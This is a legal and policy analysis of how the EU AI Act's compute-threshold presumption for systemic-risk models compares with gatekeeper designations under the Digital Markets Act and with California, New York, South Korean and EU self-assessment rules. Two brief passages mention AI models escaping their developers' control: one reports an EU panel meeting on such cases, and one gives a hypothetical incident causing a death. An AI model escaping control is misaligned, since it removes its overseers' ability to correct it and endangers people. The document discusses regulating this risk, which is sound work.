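The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the scientific panel's appointment on 1 June. Its members serve for two years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is chair and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Other members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the benchmark proposal, and Cassidy Nelson, who helped develop the model of biological attacks that Qureshi and colleagues apply to ESM3.

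The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about AI models that had escaped their developers' control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It met in person for the first time on 23 November to plan its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel would naturally consider a model like ESM3 in its work on that last group of risks.

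Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not yet in informal contact with it. Officials are likely to know least about these companies' models, so the answers could reveal a model that its provider should have notified, or one below the threshold that deserves a closer look.

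Much still depends on what providers choose to report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results independently. That ability matters most for designation, because a provider below the threshold doesn't have to declare anything.

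Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list had not appeared among the Commission's announcements by early December 2026. Until it does, a company that builds products on a model can't check whether the Commission classifies that model as having systemic risk, and outside researchers can't tell which powerful models the list leaves out.

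## What the Digital Markets Act record shows

No provider's contest under the AI Act has become public, but the Commission has been deciding similar cases since 2023 under the Digital Markets Act. This EU law restricts how the largest platform companies treat the businesses and consumers that rely on them. A search company, for example, may not favour its own services over its rivals' when it ranks results. The restrictions bind a company once the Commission designates it as a "gatekeeper", and cover only the services listed in the Commission's decision. Companies can contest designation under Article 3(5), and the AI Act's contest clause repeats much of that provision's wording.

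### The thresholds

The Digital Markets Act covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, browsers, operating systems and messaging services. A company that runs one is a gatekeeper if it meets three criteria, each of which has its own numerical presumption. The EU General Court, in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), set them out before ruling on the designation of TikTok's owner:

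| Criterion | The Commission presumes it if |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | The company had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and end users | The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
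| Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission, but it avoids designation if it disproves any one of the criteria. Successful rebuttals have mainly concerned the second criterion, that the service is an important gateway.

User numbers are more direct evidence of the presumed fact than training compute is. Having 45 million users is part of what makes a service a gateway, whereas 10^25 FLOP is only an input to a model's capabilities. If officials were equally strict and the evidence equally good, rebuttals should therefore succeed less often under the Digital Markets Act than under the AI Act.

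### The two contest clauses

The clauses ask companies for almost the same thing, but the procedures around them differ:

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to notify | Two months | Two weeks |
| When to present arguments | With the notification | With the notification |
| What to present | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" an exception | The same |
| Source of the exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
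| What to show | That the company does not meet one of the criteria | That the model presents no systemic risks |
| Rejection | The Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | The Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated and do not demonstrate the exception |
| Time limit for a first decision | 45 working days | None |
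| Doubtful cases | A market investigation, which the Commission tries to finish within five months | No special procedure |
| Duties during the contest | None; after designation the company has six months to comply | All upper-tier duties |

The Commission applies two levels of proof to rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act. If a company manifestly calls a presumption into question, the Commission opens a market investigation to collect more evidence. *The Digital Markets Act in action* (Caratozzolo, 2024) reports that the Commission accepts a rebuttal without an investigation only if the company "clearly and comprehensively" shows that it does not meet a criterion. Article 3(5) doesn't mention this quicker route, which the Commission added in practice.

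The Commission's Guidelines on the AI Act use the lower of these tests. Under the Digital Markets Act, a platform company that meets this test only gets an investigation, but the AI Act has no equivalent step. Read literally, the Guidelines would therefore let a provider leave the upper tier on the same evidence. However, the AI Act itself uses the word "demonstrate", so the Commission could insist on the higher test.

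The lack of an investigation matters most when a provider's case is plausible but unproven. Officials must then either decide from the documents they have or keep the provider waiting with its duties in force. A platform company, by contrast, loses little during an investigation because its duties have not started.

### Accepted and rejected rebuttals

The Commission has accepted most of the rebuttals it has received under the Digital Markets Act:

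| Services | Outcome | Date | Time from notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted at once | September 2023 | About 9 weeks |
| X Ads, TikTok Ads | Accepted at once | May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Accepted at once | February 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after an investigation | February 2024 | About 32 weeks |
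| X's social network | Accepted after an investigation | October 2024 | About 33 weeks |
| TikTok, Meta's Messenger | Rejected | September 2023 | About 9 weeks |

Companies won 12 of these 14 contests, or 86%. Meta also denied that its Marketplace service was a gateway in its own right (Bellissens, 2026, *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*). Counting that as a third rejection lowers the rate to 80%. All five investigations ended in the company's favour, so persuading officials to open one was in effect enough to win.

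Gmail and Outlook.com had far more users than the threshold requires, but email is an open system. A business can write to a Gmail user from any other email service, so Google cannot make businesses depend on Gmail to reach those users. Samsung's browser only slightly exceeded the user thresholds and was minor compared with Google's Chrome and Apple's Safari. It also ran on Google's browser engine and Android operating system, so Samsung seemed to depend on Google rather than act as a gatekeeper itself.

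Bing and Edge rebutted the presumption because they were much smaller than the market leaders. According to Microsoft's data, Bing had 3.6% of search engine activity, a twenty-fifth of Google's share, and Edge had 5.8% of browser activity, about a tenth of Chrome's. TikTok, whose rebuttal failed, was about half the size of Facebook or Instagram. Although the Commission has not set a ratio, these cases suggest that a service can rebut the presumption at a tenth of the leader's size but not at half.

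An AI provider can't make the same comparison so easily. Nobody can say that one model is a tenth as capable as another, because benchmark scores have no natural zero. Training compute allows such ratios, but it is a poor guide to how models rank by capability.

### Splitting services, and iPadOS

Companies have done much worse when they disputed the basic facts. According to Caratozzolo, several tried to divide one large service into smaller ones that each fell below the thresholds. Apple argued that it ran five separate app stores and that Safari was a different browser on each kind of device. The Commission rejected both claims because the versions served a common purpose.

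The Commission made an exception for operating systems because each one is made to run a particular kind of device. Apple's iPadOS was therefore counted separately from the iPhone's iOS and fell below the threshold for end users. But the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission designate a service below the thresholds after a market investigation, and it designated iPadOS in April 2024 after an investigation of just under eight months. It found that iPadOS had eleven times as many business users as the threshold requires, and that its number of end users was close to the 45 million threshold and likely to increase.

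The iPadOS decision shows that officials will designate a service that falls just short of the thresholds. The case was unusually easy, though, because Apple was already a gatekeeper, had just given officials its user numbers, and had obtained a separate count for iPadOS by arguing for it. A model slightly below 10^25 FLOP may come from a company that has never had to give the Commission any information. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations of the same type into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which also fall below the thresholds.

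### What the success rate can predict

The Digital Markets Act record is good evidence that the Commission will accept a well-documented rebuttal even under a strictly worded clause. There was reason to doubt this, because companies almost never rebut the parent-company presumption in EU cartel law. Companies have won under the Act with data showing a wide gap between their service and the leaders, which suggests that this kind of argument works.

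The 86% success rate is not a reliable estimate of how often AI providers would win. Companies choose which designations to contest, and they had not tried to rebut the presumption for most of the 22 services the Commission designated in September 2023. Several of the 14 results are also closely linked, since Microsoft made much the same argument for Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, that each was small compared with its rivals.

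Platform companies also had better evidence than most AI providers will have, because their services had been on the market for years and officials could compare their user numbers with outside data. An AI provider that notifies regulators before training has only a forecast.

The Commission also risked less by accepting these rebuttals than it might by accepting one from an AI provider. Nine of the 12 successful services belong to companies that remained gatekeepers for something else, so officials kept supervising the company even if they had misjudged one service. Only Samsung and X avoided gatekeeper status altogether. An AI provider that rebuts the presumption may have no other model in the upper tier, so if the Commission is wrong, nobody will be checking the model that should have stayed there.

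### ByteDance in court

ByteDance notified the Commission about TikTok on 3 July 2023 and submitted a rebuttal. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance answered a week later, and the Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper on 5 September. ByteDance then asked the General Court to annul the designation.

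The company argued that it only had to raise doubts about the presumptions to obtain a market investigation. The judges disagreed, holding that its arguments had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions were called into question, though it did not have to disprove them conclusively. This is a demanding standard, given that meeting it only leads to further inquiry.

ByteDance did win a point on evidence when the court held that a company may use arguments not expressed in figures, provided they relate directly to the presumptions. Otherwise some presumptions would be impossible to rebut in practice. For the third criterion, for example, the law's explanatory text mentions only the number of years in which a service met the thresholds, which is what triggers the presumption.

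Many of the facts ByteDance relied on were true, but the judges did not think they made TikTok an exception. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook, so ByteDance argued that businesses could reach them elsewhere. But by its own data, more than 65% of users on every network it listed were on two others as well. If that overlap were enough for an exemption, hardly any social network could be a gateway. The figures also left out how much time people spent on each service. An AI provider would face a similar objection if it pointed to a weakness that the leading models share, such as a tendency to invent facts.

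ByteDance also pointed out that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and that most of its market value came from China. The court replied that turnover and market value are alternatives, so missing one threshold can't by itself rebut a presumption based on the other. ByteDance could use money earned in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe, and TikTok's rapid growth suggested that ByteDance had no trouble doing so.

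ByteDance described itself as a challenger whose short videos Meta and Alphabet had copied in Reels and Shorts. The judges answered that a challenger can become a gatekeeper, and that competition from other gatekeepers does not show that smaller companies can compete. They also let the Commission disregard ByteDance's argument that designating a challenger would defeat the purpose of the law, because the argument did not relate to any of the presumptions. A young AI company that says the upper-tier duties will stop it from catching up should expect the same answer.

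ByteDance's argument that it had no "ecosystem" of connected services like Meta's failed for lack of evidence, because the company never explained how its services in the EU related to each other. The court accepted that a company doesn't have to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, but ByteDance was the party best placed to describe its own products. By the same reasoning, the Commission can expect an AI provider to document its own model thoroughly, but demanding its competitors' unpublished test results might well be excessive.

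The judgment also casts doubt on the AI Act's use of the number of registered business users as a basis for presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market. Some of ByteDance's data covered only "registered business users", whom the Commission considered a small and unrepresentative group. Registration was optional, had begun only in 2022 and was available in only some member states.

### Late evidence and harmless errors

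In court, ByteDance presented a new comparison in which TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider it. They held that a company must submit its rebuttal with its notification and cannot bring new arguments or evidence to court unless it is answering a point it had no earlier chance to address. One reason they gave was that designations must be quick.

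This rule would be harsh on AI providers, which usually have to submit their arguments before training. If the EU courts applied the ByteDance rule strictly, a provider could not use the finished model's test results to show that the Commission had been wrong to reject its forecast. The provider could reply that, unlike platform companies, it did not have its evidence when it notified. It could add that speed is a weaker reason for the rule under the AI Act, which sets the Commission no deadline.

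The General Court found three errors in the Commission's handling of the case, but none changed the result. The Commission had dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover as irrelevant, although low turnover can support a rebuttal alongside other arguments. It had also dismissed advertising revenue as irrelevant, although this can indicate how important a platform is to businesses. Finally, it had infringed ByteDance's right to be heard by finding that the company had an ecosystem without first letting it respond.

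An error in the Commission's reasoning leads to annulment only if it could have had a decisive effect on the outcome. If the Commission breached a company's right to be heard, the company need only show that a different outcome cannot be ruled out entirely. ByteDance could not show this, because the Commission had also explained why the company's argument failed if there was no ecosystem. A rejection based on several independent reasons is therefore hard to overturn in court, even when some of those reasons are wrong.

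ByteDance had also asked the court to suspend the designation during the case. According to Caratozzolo, the court's president refused on 9 February 2024 because the duties would not cause the company serious or irreparable damage. But the court agreed to an expedited trial, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation*. The judgment came on 17 July, eight months after ByteDance sued and about four months after its gatekeeper duties began.

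### The appeal, and Meta's partial victory

The appeal reached a panel of 15 judges at the Court of Justice in May 2026. TikTok's lawyer said that 70–80% of its users were also on other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok. ByteDance also complained more broadly that the presumptions cover fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched companies, according to Courthouse News. The Commission answered that the law is meant to apply before a platform becomes untouchable.

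On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court on the case, recommended dismissing the appeal. In *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Schrepel (2026) reports that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard and require arguments without easily identifiable weaknesses. But Biondi thinks the Commission must open an investigation if a company meets that standard, even though Article 3(5) uses only the word "may". The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the judges.

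Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling. He contrasts this standard with EU cases on dominant companies, where the authority must prove its case and the company can introduce new evidence in court. Contesting a designation is therefore harder than defending an ordinary competition case, as the legislature intended when it chose presumptions.

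The same standard may not apply to the AI Act. The General Court based that standard on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally", and Biondi called the General Court's use of that word "unfortunate". An AI provider could argue for a lower standard, but the Commission would point to the word "demonstrate", which on its face requires more than plausibility.

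Meta's challenge to its gatekeeper designations went better than ByteDance's. In June 2026 the General Court upheld Messenger's designation but annulled Marketplace's because the Commission had not adequately explained its reasoning, according to Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger* (2026). The law firm Harneys, in *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), calls the annulment the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation.

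The victory came 33 months after the designation and made little practical difference because the Commission had already dropped Marketplace from the list in 2025, when its user numbers fell below the threshold. An AI model can't leave the upper tier that way, because its training compute never falls.

### The same number without a right of rebuttal

The figure of 45 million users also appears in the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other harms on online services. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designates platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, visit each month. These services then owe stricter duties. No clause lets a platform avoid designation by showing that it is harmless, or lets the Commission designate a smaller one. The threshold is therefore conclusive, unlike in the Digital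 Markets Act, where it creates a rebuttable presumption.

Platforms can still dispute their user count. The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other companies, but it counts as an online platform only for the other companies' sales. It argued that the Commission should not have counted all of its more than 83 million users. In September 2025 the General Court ruled against it. Zalando could not tell which users had seen other companies' offers, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*. Even when a threshold is conclusive, uncertainty about whether a company has crossed it can count against the company, which holds the data. An AI provider could face the same problem if it can't separate the compute used for failed experiments from the compute that counts toward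 a threshold.

Zalando and Amazon also challenged the threshold itself. EU law requires like cases to be treated alike and different cases differently, unless there is an objective justification. Amazon complained that the rules treated different cases alike. It argued that they were designed for platforms that make their money from advertising and spread content, not for online shops, as eucrim reports in *Designation of Amazon as VLOP Was in Line with Fundamental Rights*. Zalando argued that the rules violated equal treatment, proportionality and legal certainty.

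The General Court rejected these arguments. In Zalando's case it reasoned that marketplaces with more than 45 million users also present a high risk, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*. Two months later it ruled against Amazon. The Brussels Times' *Amazon may remain subject to additional EU regulations, EU Court rules* (2025) quotes its finding that such platforms can harm society by distributing illegal content or undermining fundamental rights, including consumer protection. Zalando has appealed, and Amazon told AFP, in *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025), that it intended to.

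Neither company raised the hardest version of the arbitrariness objection, that a company just over the threshold is treated differently from a nearly identical competitor with 44.9 million users. Zalando was far above the threshold, and both companies objected mainly to being grouped with social networks. EU judges would probably reject this objection as well, since they normally overturn a legislature's choice of threshold only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

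A conclusive compute threshold would probably survive a similar challenge, but it would be harder to defend than one based on user numbers. A marketplace that doubles its users exposes twice as many people to any dangerous product it sells, so user numbers directly measure part of the harm. Doubling a model's training compute has no such fixed effect. If a provider challenged the AI Act's threshold as disproportionate, the Commission could reply that the provider had a chance to prove its model was an exception, a reply it could not give Zalando or Amazon.

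## AI laws that use conclusive triggers or self-assessed exemptions

California and New York have adopted conclusive compute thresholds for AI models. Their laws cover every general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, even if its capabilities are mediocre. A law can also let developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. California legislators tried this in a 2024 bill, and the EU does it for AI systems used in fields such as hiring and education.

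### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law's text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the first training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model.

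Under a second threshold, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
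| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | The same |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Also run an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty for breaking the publication and incident rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

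The revenue threshold also affects whether the Act penalizes a company for not reporting, as the last row shows. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must report a serious incident, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

SB 53 has no procedure for contesting coverage. A developer can dispute its compute count or its revenue, but it can't escape coverage by showing that its model is harmless. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, and would presumably have to prove both figures, as plaintiffs normally must.

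The same Act does shift the burden of proof in retaliation suits. An employee must first show that reporting a danger probably contributed to the mistreatment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The lack of a right to rebut burdens developers less in California than it would in the EU, because SB 53 requires less of them. A small company with a mediocre model above the threshold mainly has to publish some basic facts, which it can include in the technical documentation it releases with the model. A large company needs a safety framework, but it can use the same one for all its frontier models. Since wrongly covering a model does little harm, the legislature has less reason to fund hearings on individual cases.

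SB 53 doesn't let officials add a model below the threshold either. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend whether to update them, but only the legislature can change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

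The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three are reasons to prefer a numerical threshold to a capability test. They also count against a rebuttable presumption, since a developer that contests one doesn't know whether the law covers it until an official decides. However, the department must also check that the definition still covers models at the frontier, and the 10^26 threshold is already failing to do that.

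### Frontier models below the line

Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier-advancing models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, which is a direct test of California's threshold. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, as California's does, so a difference in counting does not fully explain why these models fall below the threshold.

A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is at eight times the EU's threshold but is not a frontier model in California. AGORA's text of the California Act doesn't require the developer to publish a transparency report or a summary of the model's risks, or to cover the model in its safety framework. If the model escapes the developer's control and someone dies, the California Act encourages the developer to report the incident but doesn't require it to.

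Some duties still apply because they attach to the developer. If any of Anthropic's models used more than 10^26 operations, the company is a frontier developer, and a large one because its revenue is far above $500 million. It must publish a safety framework for the models above that threshold. The whistleblower rules cover more models because they refer to "foundation models", a term with no compute threshold. If an employee who works on critical safety risks has good reason to believe that the model at 0.8 × 10^26 operations could cause a catastrophe, the employee can tell the attorney general. The company itself doesn't have to report that danger, but it may not retaliate against the employee.

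A company that keeps every model below 10^26 operations has none of these duties, even if it has the best model in the world and billions in revenue. As training methods improve, more companies could be in this position.

A right of rebuttal would not solve these problems, because it can only exempt models that the law already covers. To cover the models the law leaves out, California would have to lower the threshold, define frontier models by capability, or let an official designate them.

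### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The legislature first passed a version with different thresholds, then amended it to resemble California's law.

The original test for a frontier model in New York's RAISE Act combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, while companies that only use or build on other developers' models are not covered.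 The Act applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, IRMI notes.

The legislature also changed the definition of a large developer. The original definition covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

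The change matters most for well-funded start-ups. A company that has raised $2 billion and spent $400 million of it on training, but has no revenue yet, would have counted as large under the original Act but does not under the amended one. Revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can afford compliance, but it doesn't measure how powerful the company's models are.

New York's original Act also covered a distilled model, meaning a smaller model with capabilities similar to its parent's, if the computing cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra describes. California's law doesn't mention distillation. New York's rule could cover a model below 10^26 operations without any official designating it, though companies would probably have argued about what "similar" meant. By adopting California's definition, New York gave up its most direct way of covering efficient models below the threshold.

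Pozza and colleagues report that the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office. A power to make general rules differs from the European Commission's power to designate a particular model.

### South Korea's combined test

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on the most powerful AI systems and leaves the compute threshold to a government decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds criteria for how advanced the system is and how much risk it poses. The duties apply only to systems that meet the threshold and all the other criteria.

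Additional criteria of this kind can only narrow the law. A mediocre system above the compute threshold is not covered, and its developer has nothing to rebut, because compute alone creates no presumption. But a frontier system at 0.8 × 10^26 operations is not covered either, however dangerous it is. The EU can cover that system because it treats compute and designation as alternatives.

### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

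California's legislators had considered a more flexible design before SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) would have imposed heavier safety duties on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its early versions would also have covered models likely to perform about as well as those, and would have let a developer exempt its own model.

An early text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* required each developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible, and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government (CalChamber, 2024).

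Legislators soon made the determination optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption" in an amended version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A developer that couldn't predict its model's abilities could now skip the determination and accept the full duties.

The state senate passed the bill with the exemption on 21 May 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes the exemption's definition, which required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training.

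SB 1047's standard for exemption would have been demanding. A developer that sees a 10% chance that its model has a hazardous capability thinks the model is probably safe, but it can hardly exclude the possibility. The standard was also absolute, whereas the EU compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model that could help someone build a weapon would not have qualified for the exemption, even if ten other models could do the same.

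The exemption's weakness was that a developer would claim it before there was a model to test. No official had to approve the claim first. A careless or dishonest developer could have avoided most of the duties by making an optimistic forecast, even though an honest one would have struggled to rule out a capability from forecasts alone.

A committee later proposed eliminating the exemption, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The analysis lists this among several amendments meant to "clarify and strengthen" the bill. Others would have required third-party audits from 2028 and let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Under these amendments, officials could have revised the general definition, but a developer could no longer have exempted its own model.

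*Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that the removal made the bill more costly without improving safety. That is right for harmless models, whose developers would have paid for safeguards with little benefit. It is less convincing for models that developers wrongly believe are harmless, and nobody could have told the two groups apart before training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so neither version took effect.

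### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also has a self-assessed exemption for AI systems, as distinct from general-purpose models. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and migration. A system intended for one of these uses is normally "high-risk" and must meet many requirements. But *Article 6*, as published online by the European Commission, exempts a listed system from this classification if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

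A provider can't simply argue that its system is safe. It has to show that the system is intended for one of four purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

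Meeting one condition is enough for the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond these conditions, and that providers must read them narrowly.

Suppose a company sells universities a program that sorts applications by level of study. The program is exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. If an update gives each application a score, the program loses the exemption, because scoring involves a value judgement. The company also can't keep the exemption by splitting the product into a sorting program and a ranking program that work together, since the Commission would assess them as one system. Adding a human reviewer doesn't make the system exempt either.

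A system that profiles people is always high-risk, which makes profiling a conclusive trigger within an EU rule that otherwise allows exceptions. Profiling means automatically using someone's personal data to evaluate aspects of them, such as their reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of software that checks whether hiring decisions depart from a company's past practice. This software could meet the third condition for the exemption, but the provider can't use the exemption if the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

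Self-assessment is easier to defend here than it was in SB 1047. A provider chooses what its system is for and can describe it accurately before selling it, whereas a developer can only guess at the abilities of a model it hasn't trained. Hiring and education tools also far outnumber models above 10^25 FLOP, so officials could not realistically decide every case in advance.

The provider must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market. Under the Commission's draft, the assessment should state the system's intended purpose and explain why the system is on the list, why it doesn't profile anyone, and which condition applies and why. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give national authorities its assessment if they ask.

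National authorities can overrule a provider that exempts its own system. Under *Article 80*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an exempt system is high-risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it doesn't comply in time, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake may avoid a fine by correcting it promptly, but the system may already have affected thousands of job applicants.

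It is less clear who should lose a close case. In its draft, the Commission expects the provider to "demonstrate" that a condition applies, but under Article 80 the authority must find that the system is high-risk. In practice the provider has the advantage, because its system stays exempt until an authority acts.

The EU made dubious exemptions harder to spot in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, kept the exemption and the duty to register but shortened the registration form. The European Commission's updated text of *Annex VIII* still requires a provider to name the condition it relies on. But the provider no longer has to give a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available. Statewatch's *Annex II* contains the original wording of both deleted entries.

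The European Parliament and the Council said the shorter form would reduce costs, and noted that authorities can still request the full assessment. But an authority needs a reason to request it, and a database entry that describes a hiring tool and cites "preparatory task" gives little indication of whether the claim is sound. Article 6 gives rejected applicants and journalists no right to see the assessment.

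The Digital Omnibus also postponed the requirements for systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often providers misuse the exemption.

The table compares these rules with the EU's procedure for general-purpose models. It leaves out South Korea's.

| Rule | Who decides | Who bears the burden | Do duties apply meanwhile? | Does it reach below the line? |
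|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The Commission | The provider above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission below it | Yes above the line; below it, only after designation | Yes, through designation |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody assesses the model; compute and revenue settle the matter | Presumably the state, if a developer disputes the figures in court | Yes | No, except that whistleblower rules cover smaller models of frontier developers |
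| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Presumably as in California | Yes, from January 2027 | No; the original Act covered some distilled models |
| SB 1047's exemption (2024, never in force) | The developer, before training | The developer | Mostly not, once it claimed the exemption | Yes, for models likely to perform as well as those above it |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The provider, but an authority can overrule it | The provider must document its case; in practice the authority must act to overturn it | No | There is no numerical line; the Commission can add uses to the list |

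## Less arbitrariness against more litigation and discretion

California's threshold leaves officials almost nothing to decide about a particular model. The EU's threshold is a rebuttable presumption, so officials there must make a decision each time a provider contests its classification. They also decide whether to designate models below the threshold. These decisions cost money and some will be wrong, so they are worthwhile only if they make the threshold noticeably less arbitrary.

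### The size of the cliff

The two near-identical models at 0.99 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP offer a way to measure arbitrariness. Let r be the chance that the Commission releases the model just above the threshold from the upper tier, and d the chance that it designates the model just below. The provider above the threshold then ends up with the upper-tier duties with probability 1 − r, and its competitor with probability d. The difference between the two is the height of the cliff at the line:

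J = (1 − r) − d

| Design | r | d | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contests and designations that often succeed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Contests and designations that rarely happen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

When J is 1, the threshold decides the outcome entirely, and when J is 0, it has no effect. A law like the one in the last row has a presumption, a hearing and a power of designation, yet its threshold is almost as decisive as that of a law with none of these.

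The chance of release, r, covers every provider just above the threshold, including those that never contest. It equals the share of providers that contest multiplied by the share of contests that succeed. If one in twenty providers contests and 86% of contests succeed, the rate for companies under the Digital Markets Act, r is 0.043. Raising the success rate to 100% would increase r to 0.05, while doubling the number of equally good contests would increase it to 0.086. A legislature that wants a less abrupt threshold should therefore focus less on the burden of proof than on why so few providers would contest.

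The duties apply during a contest, so r also overstates a successful provider's relief. Suppose a provider sells a model for two years, and the Commission decides contests six months into that period and designates models twelve months into it. A provider that wins its contest then has the duties for a quarter of the two years, and a designated provider avoids them for half. Weighted by time, an r of 0.3 becomes 0.225 and a d of 0.1 becomes 0.05, so J rises from 0.6 to about 0.73.

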